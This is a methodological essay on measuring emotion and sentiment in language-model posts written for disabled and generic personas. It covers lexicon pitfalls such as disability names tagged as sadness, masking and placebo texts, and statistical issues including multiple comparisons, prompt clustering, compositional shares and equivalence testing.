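The simplest alternative is to count emotion words per 100 words of text. If two 200-word posts each have five sadness words, but one has 20 emotion words in total and the other has 40, their sadness shares are 25% and 12.5%, even though both have 2.5 sadness words per 100. Because a share depends on how many other emotion words a post contains, reporting both measures would reveal whether a higher sadness share in the disabled condition comes from more sadness words or fewer words for other emotions.

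Another option is to replace the yes-or-no tags with intensity scores. *The NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon (NRC-EIL)*, from National Research Council Canada, covers the same eight emotions but scores each word from 0 to 1, so a word for mild unease can count less than a word for terror. These scores come from best–worst scaling, in which raters see four words at a time and pick the ones that express an emotion most and least. This is easier to do consistently than giving each word a number.

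In Teodorescu and Mohammad's 2022 tests, intensity scores generally worked better than yes-or-no tags for the four emotions, although English fear was an exception in larger groups. Ignoring weakly associated words also improved results. The best cut-off was about 0.75 for anger but only 0.25 for fear, and they found these values on the same data they used for testing, so other texts may need different ones. Researchers could easily repeat a disability comparison using only the strongest words. If a gap disappeared, it probably came from the weakly associated words.

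### VADER on long posts

Unlike EmoLex, VADER takes some context into account, but its context rules are meant for short messages. In 200-word posts, they create problems in addition to the flattening of high scores.

*Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, multiplies a word's rating by −0.74 if one of the three words before it is a negation, so "not happy" scores negative. The list of negations includes "despite", so if "pain" is rated −2, "despite the pain" scores +1.48. "Despite" was typical of the disability versions of Wu and Ebling's biographies, so this rule could partly explain why those versions sometimes scored higher than the originals.

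VADER also halves the ratings of everything before the first "but" in a text and multiplies everything after it by 1.5. This is a sensible way to give the writer's conclusion more weight in a single sentence, though in a whole post one "but" can change the weight of every paragraph. Gemini's autistic persona lists several difficulties and then writes, "But I'm also incredibly proud of who I am". If that is the first "but" in the post, VADER halves the weight of the difficulties and increases the weight of the pride by half. It therefore tends to give more positive scores to stories that move from suffering to triumph.

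Bombieri and colleagues count a post as positive if it scores above 0.05, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as the typical threshold. Under VADER's formula, a score of 0.05 requires a total rating of about 0.2, which is less than a single mildly positive word contributes, and a score of 0.5 requires about 2.2. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results would avoid most of these problems. The package's description, PyPI's *vader sentiment*, mentions an example that splits longer texts this way.

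### Trained classifiers and language models as raters

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and it can use a whole sentence instead of isolated words. Its main advantage over lexicons is on single texts and small groups of texts. In Teodorescu and Mohammad's 2023 comparison, the 2019 model RoBERTa reached a correlation of 0.96 with human sentiment ratings for individual tweets and 0.997 for groups of 300. Lexicons were nearly as good for the large groups. The comparison covered only sentiment and included no chat models, which can use much more context than 2019 classifiers.

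The choice of labels may matter more than accuracy when measuring portrayals of disability. GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that Google released in 2020, has labels for 27 emotions, including admiration, pride and caring. These are closer to what critics of inspirational portrayals object to than trust or anticipation are, but there is no label for pity. Because the comments are mostly short and informal, classifiers trained on them may misclassify the polished posts that language models write.

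Bombieri and colleagues' 2026 study analysed the same posts with VADER, EmoLex and a classifier trained to detect signs of depression in social media posts. Among the posts by disabled personas, the classifier flagged 15 of Gemini's 360, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's, even though a sixth of each set came from a persona with depression. It also flagged almost none of the generic posts, so neither the classifier nor VADER clearly separated the disabled personas' posts from the generic ones, whereas the EmoLex shares did differ. EmoLex was therefore the most sensitive of the three for this purpose, but not necessarily the most accurate, because a systematic error in its tags would also produce a difference.

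Researchers could also use a chat model to judge things that a word list can't measure, such as how sad the persona is, whether the narrator pities anyone, or whether the anger is aimed at a building or at the persona's own body. This risks circularity, because a model that associates blindness with sadness may rate a post as sad because it mentions blindness. Even simple judgements need checking. Bombieri and colleagues used Mixtral to pick out Reddit posts in which disabled people wrote about themselves, and it was right 78% of the time, so three people reviewed a sample of its selections. A current model would probably do better.

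A direct test would be to have people rate the emotions in a few hundred of the generated posts, with equal numbers from each condition, and compare each instrument's scores with their ratings. The average error in each condition would be the useful figure, because an instrument can correlate well with human ratings overall and still overstate the sadness in one group's posts.

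## When the name of a disability is itself counted as an emotion

The prompt can cause this kind of error. A model asked to introduce a blind person will usually mention blindness, and EmoLex links the word "blindness" to emotion. The post therefore gains an emotion word just because the persona has named their disability.

Bombieri and colleagues list the emotion-linked words that most distinguish the disabled condition from the generic one. Five of the top ten name a disability: "disability", "cerebral", "palsy", "depression" and "blindness". Generic personas would rarely need these words. If the words are tagged with negative emotions, naming the disability raises a post's negative emotion shares regardless of the rest of its content.

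### Which names count

Bombieri and colleagues do not report which emotion each of these words has, but anyone with EmoLex can look it up. Mohammad, in *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, also offers the original ratings for about 25,000 word senses on a four-level scale, which would show how strongly people connected "blindness" with sadness. Without that check, it is only an assumption that the names of disabilities are tagged with sadness. The assumption is plausible because Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, an audit of EmoLex, show that it links "atherosclerosis" to fear and sadness, and "biopsy" to fear. If Bombieri and colleagues also counted EmoLex's positive and negative sentiment tags as emotions, some of the listed names may have no tag for any of the eight emotions.

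Other names apparently have no emotion tag. "Autism", "deaf" and "deafness" are missing from the list, although they must appear far more often in the text for the autistic and deaf personas than in the text for "a person". "Blind" is missing too, so "I am blind" and "I live with blindness" probably get different counts. The prompt used "a person with blindness", and models tend to repeat a prompt's wording. If it had used "a blind person", the sadness share might have been lower even if the portrayal were the same.

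### What four mentions do to a post

Suppose a post has 40 emotion-tagged words, of which 12 count as joy (30%) and 4 as sadness (10%). The persona then mentions the disability four times, using a word tagged only with sadness. The shares become

sadness share = (4 + 4) / (40 + 4) = 18.2%

joy share = 12 / (40 + 4) = 27.3%

Sadness has nearly doubled and joy has fallen, although the post has as many joyful words as before. The size of the effect depends on the disability. Each mention of "cerebral palsy" adds two listed words, while "autism" seems to add none. The table shows the same post with each name added four times, assuming that every listed name counts only as sadness.

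| Name added four times | Emotion words added | Sadness share | Joy share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "disability", "blindness" or "depression" | 4 | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| "cerebral palsy" | 8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "autism" or "deafness" | 0 | 10.0% | 30.0% |

If each of the six disabled personas wrote this post, their average sadness share would be 16.6%, or 6.6 points above that of a generic persona who wrote it without naming a disability. The persona with cerebral palsy would also look much sadder than the deaf one. Counting emotion words per 100 words of text would keep the joy score from falling, but the sadness score would still rise.

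Counting disability names as sadness words can't explain everything that Bombieri and colleagues found. Extra sadness words lower the share of every other emotion, yet the trust share was higher in the disabled condition for two of the three models. The error also can't explain why the generated posts looked more positive than those by disabled Reddit users. The models used "blindness", "palsy" and "disability" more than those users did, which should have made the generated posts look more negative. (The word "disabled" works the other way, since the Reddit users wrote it more often.) So the finding that needs rechecking is that disabled personas sound more negative than generic ones.

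### Sentiment programs have the same problem

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson wrote ten templates for the matched sentences in *Automated Ableism*, such as "I have a ___ friend" and "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden". Half were neutral and half included an emotional word. They filled the gaps with clinical disability terms such as "hearing loss", everyday ones such as "deaf", terms for non-disabled people such as "neurotypical", or common adjectives such as "new", then corrected the grammar by hand. The resulting test set, BITS, has 1,920 sentences. An earlier version, in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Narayanan Venkit and Wilson, 2021), had 1,126.

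For each program, they averaged the difference between a sentence's score with the term and its score without any group term:

average change = mean of (score with term − score without term)

Besides VADER, they tested TextBlob, a free programming library; DistilBERT, a small neural network; and Google's commercial language service.

| Program | Clinical disability terms | Everyday disability terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Common adjectives |
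| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

VADER's drop of 0.25 is large on a scale from −1 to +1. Google's drop of 0.04 is much less convincing. The paper counts it as significant evidence of bias, but ordinary adjectives lowered Google's scores by slightly more.

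The effect varies widely between terms, which the averages don't show. VADER's score fell by 0.57 for "attention deficit disorder" and 0.47 for "depression", but hardly moved for "autism" or "visual impairment". It rose by the same amount, 0.012, for "deaf", "autistic" and "mentally handicapped", which suggests that VADER's word list has no rating for them. TextBlob's score didn't change for "depression" but fell by 0.34 for "deaf". A researcher's choice of program could therefore change which disability gets the most negative score.

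Using a trained model does not avoid the problem. DistilBERT does not use a list of rated words, yet its score fell for all ten disability terms. The paper's figures for the size of the drop are inconsistent. The drops for individual clinical terms average 0.33, while the table of group results gives 0.13, but both show a drop.

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson also swapped the terms into sentences from Reddit and Twitter, producing 4,201 sentences. Those with clinical disability terms averaged −0.27 on VADER, and those with terms for non-disabled people averaged 0.02, so the effect isn't limited to invented sentences.

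The effect on VADER's scores should be much weaker in long, cheerful posts, where the scores level off near their maximum. EmoLex shares do not level off in this way, so four mentions of the disability can still move them by several points.

### Mistakes in the lexicon, or a record of prejudice?

One possible remedy is a corrected version of EmoLex, which Zad and colleagues produced after reviewing all 4,463 words that had an emotion tag. They estimate that about a third of these words have tags that suit only one part of speech. "Console", for example, is tagged with sadness, which makes sense for the verb meaning to comfort someone but not for the noun meaning a small table. They estimate that about 10% have tags that fit only in particular contexts, and about 5% have tags that are plain mistakes or prejudices. The last group includes "fat" and "lesbian", both tagged with disgust and sadness,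 and "mosque", tagged with anger. These percentages are rough guesses, as Zad and colleagues did not count the entries of each kind.

They partly blame the survey behind the lexicon. Respondents rated how much a word was associated with an emotion, but never how much it was not, which may have led them to look for a connection. A sighted person asked how much "blindness" is associated with sadness could easily find one.

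To correct the list, Zad and colleagues gave each word a separate entry for each part of speech, which produced 6,166 entries. Two of them reviewed every entry and removed all emotion tags from 2,480. They then tested an emotion detector on sentences from fairy tales, using F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 rose from 0.435 with the original tags to 0.484 with the corrected ones. The detector improved but was still unreliable, and a test on fairy tales is weak evidence of how it would perform on posts about disability. The corrected list is free for non-commercial use, according to ISLRN. None of the examples in the paper is the name of a disability, so anyone using the list would still have to check whether "blindness" kept its tag.

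Mohammad (2020), who co-created EmoLex, argues by contrast in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* that the lexicon records how people perceive words, and that there is no single correct answer. Even entries that reflect prejudice can be useful evidence about the society that produced them.

A sadness tag on "blindness" would be wrong for this experiment, even if it accurately reflected what most raters associated with the word. The researcher wants to know whether a language model associates blindness with sadness, but the tag would count the word as sadness every time it appeared, whatever the model wrote about it.

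### When topic words change the conclusion

In *Two is better than one*, Czarnek and Stillwell (2022) found that such words changed the answer to whether people write more positively as they get older. They analysed nearly 5 million tweets by 3,573 people aged 18 to 78, using EmoLex and LIWC, a commercial word-counting program whose lists were compiled by experts. Both showed positive words becoming more common until about age 50. After that, they fell sharply according to LIWC, but kept rising until 65 and then levelled off according to EmoLex. Using EmoLex alone would have supported a well-known theory that older people concentrate on pleasant experiences, whereas using LIWC alone would have counted against it.

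The two programs gave different results for positive language mainly because older people tweeted more about politics, and EmoLex counts words such as "president", "democracy" and "justice" as positive. When Czarnek and Stillwell removed 187 positive and 22 negative political words, the two programs gave similar results for positive language. The programs' results still differed on whether the youngest or the oldest people wrote most negatively.

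This check was partly circular because Czarnek and Stillwell removed the political words that people used more when their LIWC scores were lower, which was bound to bring EmoLex closer to LIWC. The check therefore doesn't prove that LIWC was right, but it does show that a difference in what two groups write about can look like a difference in how they feel. Mentions of disability could easily have the same effect in a comparison between disabled and generic personas. The problem does not depend on using emotion shares, since Czarnek and Stillwell divided emotion word counts by all the words in a person's tweets.

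### Masking names and removing tags

The simplest remedy is masking, or replacing the names of disabilities with a neutral placeholder before counting. In the worked example, this returns sadness to 10% and joy to 30%. For a plain word count, deleting the emotion tags for these names from the lexicon has the same effect and is in line with Mohammad's advice on unsuitable entries.

Masking is more flexible because it lets a researcher treat the same word differently in different places. "Hearing" and "loss" are both on Bombieri and colleagues' list, and a researcher could mask "hearing loss" while still counting the loss of a parent. "Depression" is harder because it can mean a condition ("I was diagnosed with depression at nineteen") or a feeling ("I sank into depression after the call"). Someone has to read the sentences, or have a language model sort them and then check a sample.

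It is also hard to decide which words to exclude. "Cane" is on the emotion word list, perhaps because it can also mean a stick for beating people, but in a blind persona's post it is more likely to mean a mobility aid. Excluding only the names of disabilities would leave "cane" in the emotion count.

Researchers should choose which words to remove before they see the results, since otherwise they could keep removing words until the gap disappeared. They should also apply the same list to every condition and to the human baseline. They should scrutinize positive words as closely as negative ones, because removing only negative words would make the disabled personas look more cheerful than their posts justify. According to Zad and colleagues, EmoLex counts "create" as joy and "explain" as trust, and both words are more typical of the disabled condition. When Gemini's autistic persona proposes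 to "create a more inclusive and understanding world", the word "create" adds to the joy count.

### Second instruments and placebo texts

Czarnek and Stillwell recommend using at least two lexicons built by different methods, and regard a conclusion as reliable if both support it. That standard is too lenient for disability. VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT all gave lower scores to sentences containing "blind", so a researcher could get the same wrong answer from all three. Disagreement is more useful because it shows which words to inspect. LIWC would be only a partial check on EmoLex, because the 2015 version that Czarnek and Stillwell used has separate lists for anxiety, anger and sadness, but not for trust, disgust or surprise.

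A researcher can test an instrument directly with a placebo text, which is a post from the generic condition with the name of a disability added and nothing else changed. For example, Mixtral's generic persona "Marie, a nature lover" could become "Marie, a blind nature lover" and still go hiking and visit the museum. Any change in the scores must come from the added word. With EmoLex, the researcher could calculate this change from the tags, but classifiers and chat models have no tags, so placebos are most valuable for testing them. Placebo texts apply the method of *Automated Ableism* to whole posts.

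Subtracting the placebo effect from the measured gap can remove too much. Suppose a generic post has 4 sadness words out of 40 emotion words (10%), and a disabled persona's post has 12 out of 60 (20%), including four mentions of the disability. Adding four such words to the generic post raises its sadness share by 8.2 points, and subtracting that from the 10-point gap leaves only 1.8 points. Masking the four mentions in the disabled persona's post instead gives 8 out of 56 (14.3%), a gap of 4.3 points. The results differ because four words change the share more in a post with fewer emotion words. It is therefore better to also make placebos from the disabled personas' posts, by replacing the disability with a trait that has no emotion tag.

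The replacement should be neutral, but the common adjectives in the 2023 version of BITS included "good" and "great". Narayanan Venkit and Wilson had used "tall" and "muscular", among others, which make better placebos. No placebo works well for depression, because mentioning depression in an account of a perfect day changes what the account means, and a careful human reader might also find the new version sadder.

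### Words that belong in the count

Some tagged words should stay in the count, even though they are typical of posts about disability. "Struggle", "battle" and "isolated" are among the words that distinguish the disabled condition, but no prompt told the models to use them. If a model writes about a struggle for a blind persona and about a hike for a generic one, that difference is part of the portrayal, and removing "struggle" would hide the negative framing that the researcher is looking for.

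A reasonable rule is to mask words from the prompt and their synonyms, while keeping the other words the model adds. This would remove "blindness" and "cerebral palsy" but keep "struggle" and "frustration".

Repeating the name of a disability is a different fault from sadness, and researchers can measure it separately by counting mentions per post. The argument for counting the names as emotion is that the prompt supplies a name only once, and the model decides how often to repeat it. A persona who mentions blindness in every paragraph has been reduced to a disability. The models' posts may have this fault, since they used several of these names more than the Reddit users did.

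For the depression persona, the rule would remove some real expressions of sadness along with the diagnosis. Researchers could report the persona's sadness share both with and without the word "depression".

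## Testing whether an emotion difference is real

Once a researcher has decided which words to count, each emotion has an average share in the disabled condition and another in the generic condition. Because the models write a different post every time, even two batches of posts from the same generic prompts would have slightly different averages. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

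Bombieri and colleagues used the t-test and counted a gap as significant when p was below 0.05. They tested eight emotions in each of three models, and 20 of the 24 comparisons were significant. They don't say which version of the t-test they used, report effect sizes, or mention any correction for multiple tests in either the paper or its appendix.

### The t-test

The two-sample t-test divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, which is the amount the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment:

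t = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m* is the mean emotion share in a condition, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely individual posts spread around that mean) and *n* is the number of posts.

Suppose that sadness shares average 14% in the disabled condition and 12% in the generic one, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both. With 360 posts in each, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/360), or 0.75 points, and t is 2/0.75, or about 2.7. The p-value is about 0.007, meaning that if the true averages were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 times in 1,000. The p-value is not the probability that the averages are equal.

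A 95% confidence interval is more informative. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language model tests, defines the interval as the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the interval is 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the data fit a trivial gap about as well as a fairly large one.

Many posts contain no disgust words, so emotion shares do not follow a bell curve, but averages of several hundred independent posts nearly do. The more important limitation is that the test accounts only for chance variation, so it cannot detect counting errors such as treating "blindness" as a sadness word.

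### Significance and size

Cohen's *d* expresses a gap in standard deviations:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *s*

In the example, *d* is 2/10, or 0.2, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. With *n* posts in each condition, a gap is significant at the 0.05 level when *d* exceeds roughly 1.96 × √(2/*n*). For 360 posts per condition, that is 0.15, or 1.5 percentage points in the example. If each post has 40 emotion words, a 1.5-point gap means three more sadness words in every five posts. With a gap that size, a random post from the disabled condition would have a higher sadness share than a random post from the comparison condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

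With 10,000 posts in each condition, a *d* of 0.03 would be statistically significant. Posts cost very little to generate, so a researcher can make almost any gap significant by adding more.

Cohen's *d* can also mislead. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns that effect sizes need careful interpretation because models often give less varied responses than people do. If the standard deviation in the example were 4 points instead of 10, the same 2-point gap would have a *d* of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. Researchers should therefore also report the gap in percentage points.

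### Twenty-four tests

If no emotion differed between the conditions, each test would still have a 5% chance of a significant result, so 24 tests would produce 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false positives on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. This chance is usually smaller when the tests overlap. For six comparisons among four models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives 26% under independence but about 19% in a simulation. The average stays at 1.2 whether or not the tests overlap, because overlap only makes false positives more likely to occur together.

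The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests, p must be below 0.05/24, or 0.0021, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. With 360 posts per condition, a gap then needs a *d* of about 0.23 to be significant. Holm's version gives the same protection but is slightly easier to pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

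The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false positives but limits their expected proportion among the significant results. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k*/*m*) × 0.05

where *k* is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant. The table applies both corrections to invented p-values for one model's eight emotions.

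| Position | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

Six results pass without a correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni.

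The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would probably change little in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*. Its threshold for the twentieth of 24 p-values is 0.042, so if all 20 significant p-values are below that, all 20 results would remain significant. Working out how many would remain significant under Bonferroni requires the exact p-values. Correction would matter more if each disability were tested separately, because six disabilities, eight emotions and three models make 144 tests. At the 0.05 level, these would produce an average of 7.2 false positives if none of the differences were real.

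A correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automatically applies the correction to all of them. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and correcting those with Holm's method, then using Benjamini–Hochberg for a limited set of exploratory comparisons.

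### Posts from the same prompt

A more serious problem is that the t-test treats all 360 posts in a condition as independent. If a prompt asking about the day's emotions tends to produce sadder posts, all the posts generated from it share that tendency, so each additional one adds little information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much posts from the same prompt resemble each other. It is the fraction of the variation between posts that comes from differences between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the resulting loss of information, known as the design effect. Dividing the number of posts by it gives the effective sample size:

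effective sample size = *n* / [1 + ρ(*k* − 1)]

where *k* is the number of posts per prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.2. The generic condition has 60 posts from each of 6 prompts, so its 360 posts are worth 360/12.8, or about 28 independent ones. The disabled condition has 10 posts from each of 36 prompts, and its 360 posts are worth 360/2.8, or about 129.

The gap in the invented example is still 2 points, but its standard error rises from 0.75 to 2.1 points and t falls to about 1, which is far from significant. Miller found a similar increase on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

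The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and measurements from other kinds of model output vary widely. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, found 0.07 for responses to the same item. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts run 100 times each. Their figures imply a within-model correlation of about 0.31 for the number of ideas and 0.82 for their originality. The next table shows what each value would mean for the 2-point gap.

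| Correlation | Where the value comes from | Generic posts, effective number | Disabled posts, effective number | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Ordinary t-test | 360 | 360 | 2.7 |
| 0.07 | *AMEL* | 70 | 221 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | Assumption | 28 | 129 | 1.0 |
| 0.31 | Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 19 | 95 | 0.8 |
| 0.82 | Haase and colleagues, originality | 7 | 43 | 0.5 |

Creativity scores are not emotion shares, so the right value for the released posts could lie anywhere in this range.

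Repeating each prompt more often would help little. At a correlation of 0.2, six prompts can never provide more information than 6/0.2, or 30, independent posts, so running each generic prompt 600 times instead of 60 would raise the effective number only from 28 to just under 30. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can turn variation between repeats, which averaging reduces, into variation between prompts, which more repeats cannot reduce.

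Ignoring the problem also raises the false positive rate well above 5%. If ρ were 0.2 and the prompts in the two conditions were unrelated, an ordinary t-test would find a significant gap about 48% of the time when no real gap existed. Twenty-four such tests would then produce about 12 false positives on average, rather than the 1.2 expected at a 5% rate.

### Comparing like with like

However, the prompts in the two conditions are related because they share five activities, and this lowers the true error rate. If asking for the day's emotions makes every persona sadder, the effect largely cancels when the researcher compares only the disabled and generic posts from that request.

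To use this, the researcher averages the posts for each activity in each condition, then subtracts one condition's average from the other's. Suppose the five sadness gaps are 3, 2, 1, 2.5 and 1.5 points. Their mean is again 2, but their standard deviation is only 0.79, so the standard error is 0.79/√5, or 0.35, and t is 5.7. With five gaps, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0 to 3.0 points. The same average gap is now clearly significant because it is similar for every activity. If the gaps had been 12, −6, 5, −4 and 3, the mean would still have been 2, but it would not have been significant because the gaps vary so much.

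This calculation treats the six disabled personas as a fixed set. It can show whether their average gap holds across activities, but not whether the gap would hold for other disabilities.

### When repeats do count as independent

Whether prompts need this treatment depends on the claim. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, may be independent draws from what the model would write. If a researcher claims only that GPT-4o-mini writes sadder posts for these 36 prompts than for those 6, the prompts are fixed and only the repeated answers vary by chance. The ordinary t-test then gives a t that is slightly too small. At a correlation of 0.2, the correct t in the invented example would be 3.0 instead of 2.7.

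Bombieri and colleagues make a broader claim about how language models represent disability. Their six activities stand for the many things people do on social media, and another researcher might have chosen others. Activities should therefore count as a sample, so the variation between them is part of the uncertainty. The three models should be treated as fixed, because the researchers chose them deliberately and three are too few to represent language models in general. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also treats prompts as random and models as fixed.

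### Three ways to keep prompts together

A mixed-effects model estimates the average gap and the variation between activities at the same time. A simple version for one emotion and one language model is

share = *a* + *gD* + *u* + *vD* + *e*

where *D* is 1 for a disabled persona and 0 for "a person", and *a* is the average generic share. The average gap is *g*. Each activity has its own *u*, which raises or lowers the share in both conditions, and its own *v*, which makes its gap larger or smaller than average. Everything else about a post goes into *e*. A fuller version would add a term for each disability.

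These models are most useful when the design is uneven or has several overlapping groupings. Lin notes that averaging first gives equivalent results when every activity has the same number of posts. Lin also suggests having about 20 or more groups for stable estimates, and five activities is far fewer.

A prompt-level permutation test makes fewer assumptions than the paired t-test. If naming a disability made no difference, the labels "disabled" and "generic" would be interchangeable within each activity, and swapping them would reverse the sign of that activity's gap. The researcher tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average gap is at least as far from zero as the real one. Five activities allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Since all five invented gaps are positive, only the real combination and the one with every sign reversed are that extreme, so p is 2/32, or about 0.06.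 This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five activities, so it cannot reach 0.05 however large the gaps are. The paired t-test gave a much smaller p-value because it also assumed that the gaps follow a bell curve, and five numbers are too few to check that assumption.

To estimate a confidence interval with the cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws activities at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the posts for each activity drawn, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Resampling individual posts would wrongly treat posts from the same activity as independent. Lin treats the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods because it cannot make up for having few groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for related methods at about 50 groups and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% error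 rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin doubts that any single cut-off works for every design.

### Eight shares that move together

The 20 significant results are also not independent, because the eight emotion shares have a common denominator and overlapping tags. If each share is a percentage of all tags, the shares add up to 100% and the eight gaps between groups must add up to zero. A 4-point fall in joy then requires a combined 4-point rise in the other seven emotions. Bombieri and colleagues used shares of words, which are still linked, but less tightly.

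Statisticians call data with a constant total "compositional." The standard approach is to replace shares with the logarithms of their ratios, as Greenacre (2021) explains in *Compositional data analysis*. Suppose a post has 40 emotion tags, including 12 for joy and 4 for sadness. Ten extra trust tags would lower joy from 30% to 24% and sadness from 10% to 8%, but the log-ratio of joy to sadness would stay at ln(12/4), or 1.10. This ratio changes only if the number of joy or sadness tags changes.

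To avoid choosing pairs, the centred log-ratio compares each emotion with the average of all eight:

clr(*xᵢ*) = ln(*xᵢ*) − [ln(*x*₁) + … + ln(*x*₈)] / 8

Many posts have no disgust words, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026), which uses this formula to tell languages apart, adds a small number to every count, which is the usual solution. The choice of number matters for rare emotions. If it is 0.5, going from no disgust words to one changes the logarithm by ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.10, while going from 10 joy words to 11 changes it by 0.09. If it is 0.1, the first disgust word changes the logarithm by 2.40, so one stray word could dominate the comparison. Pooling all the posts from a prompt before taking logarithms would remove most of the zeros.

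Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that researchers can analyse complete compositions on their original scale, without log-ratios, and that the results are simpler and often more valid to interpret. For emotion shares, percentage points are easier to understand than log-ratios. A sensible compromise is to report percentage points and check the result with both log-ratios and the rates of emotion words per 100 words of text, which don't have to add up to a fixed total.

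A joint test asks whether the emotional profile as a whole differs, so it produces one p-value instead of eight. The best-known is Hotelling's:

*T*² = **g**ᵀ **S**⁻¹ **g**

where **g** is the list of average gaps and **S** records how much each gap varies and how the gaps vary together. With one emotion, *T*² is just the square of t. With eight, a rise in fear adds little if it always accompanies a rise in sadness. If the shares add up to 100%, the researcher must drop one emotion or use log-ratios designed for the purpose, because the eighth share contains no new information.

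Hotelling's test requires more independent units than emotions, so five activities are too few for eight emotions. The researcher can instead use a permutation test, with the sum of the squares of the eight average gaps as the test statistic. When the test reverses the signs for an activity, it reverses all eight gaps together, which preserves the correlations between emotions. This test still cannot produce a p-value below 0.05 with five activities, but it could with more.

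### Claiming that there is no gap

Four of the 24 comparisons were not significant, but this doesn't show that those emotions were equal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one. A non-significant t-test is therefore not enough to support a company's claim that its new model treats disabled and generic personas alike, because even a biased model could get that result if too few posts were tested.

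In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no gap. The researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out gaps that large or larger in either direction. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval, the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between the negative and positive values of the chosen gap.

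Suppose the limits are −2 and +2 points and the observed gap is 0.4. With a standard error of 0.75, the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.6, which is within the limits, so the researcher can call the conditions equivalent. With the standard error of 2.1 that allows for repeated prompts, the interval runs from about −3.1 to 3.9, and the result is inconclusive. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of how repetition affects belief, explains that a gap can be both statistically significant and equivalent. With 5,000 independent posts in each condition, a gap of 0.5 points would be reliably above zero but still too small to matter.

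Choosing the limits is hard. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain, who say they feel slightly better once their rating changes by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Researchers could look for a similar threshold for emotion by showing disabled readers pairs of posts and finding the smallest gap they notice. Without such evidence, some researchers choose a conventional value, as *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* did with a *d* of 0.10. If the standard deviation is 10 points, this puts the limits 1 point either side of zero. Even with independent posts and an observed gap of exactly zero, a study would need more than 540 posts per condition to establish equivalence within those limits, and Bombieri and colleagues had 360 per model.

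### An analysis recipe

1. Before generating any posts, name the main comparisons and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Use more activities and fewer repeats. The matched design described earlier has 240 posts per persona from 6 activities, 4 wordings and 10 runs. Using 24 activities, 2 wordings and 5 runs gives the same total. If posts about the same activity have a correlation of 0.2, those 240 posts are worth about 86 independent ones instead of 27. Different wordings of a request belong to the same group, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).
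3. Mask the names of the disabilities, average the emotion shares for each activity and persona, and subtract the comparison persona's average for the same activity.
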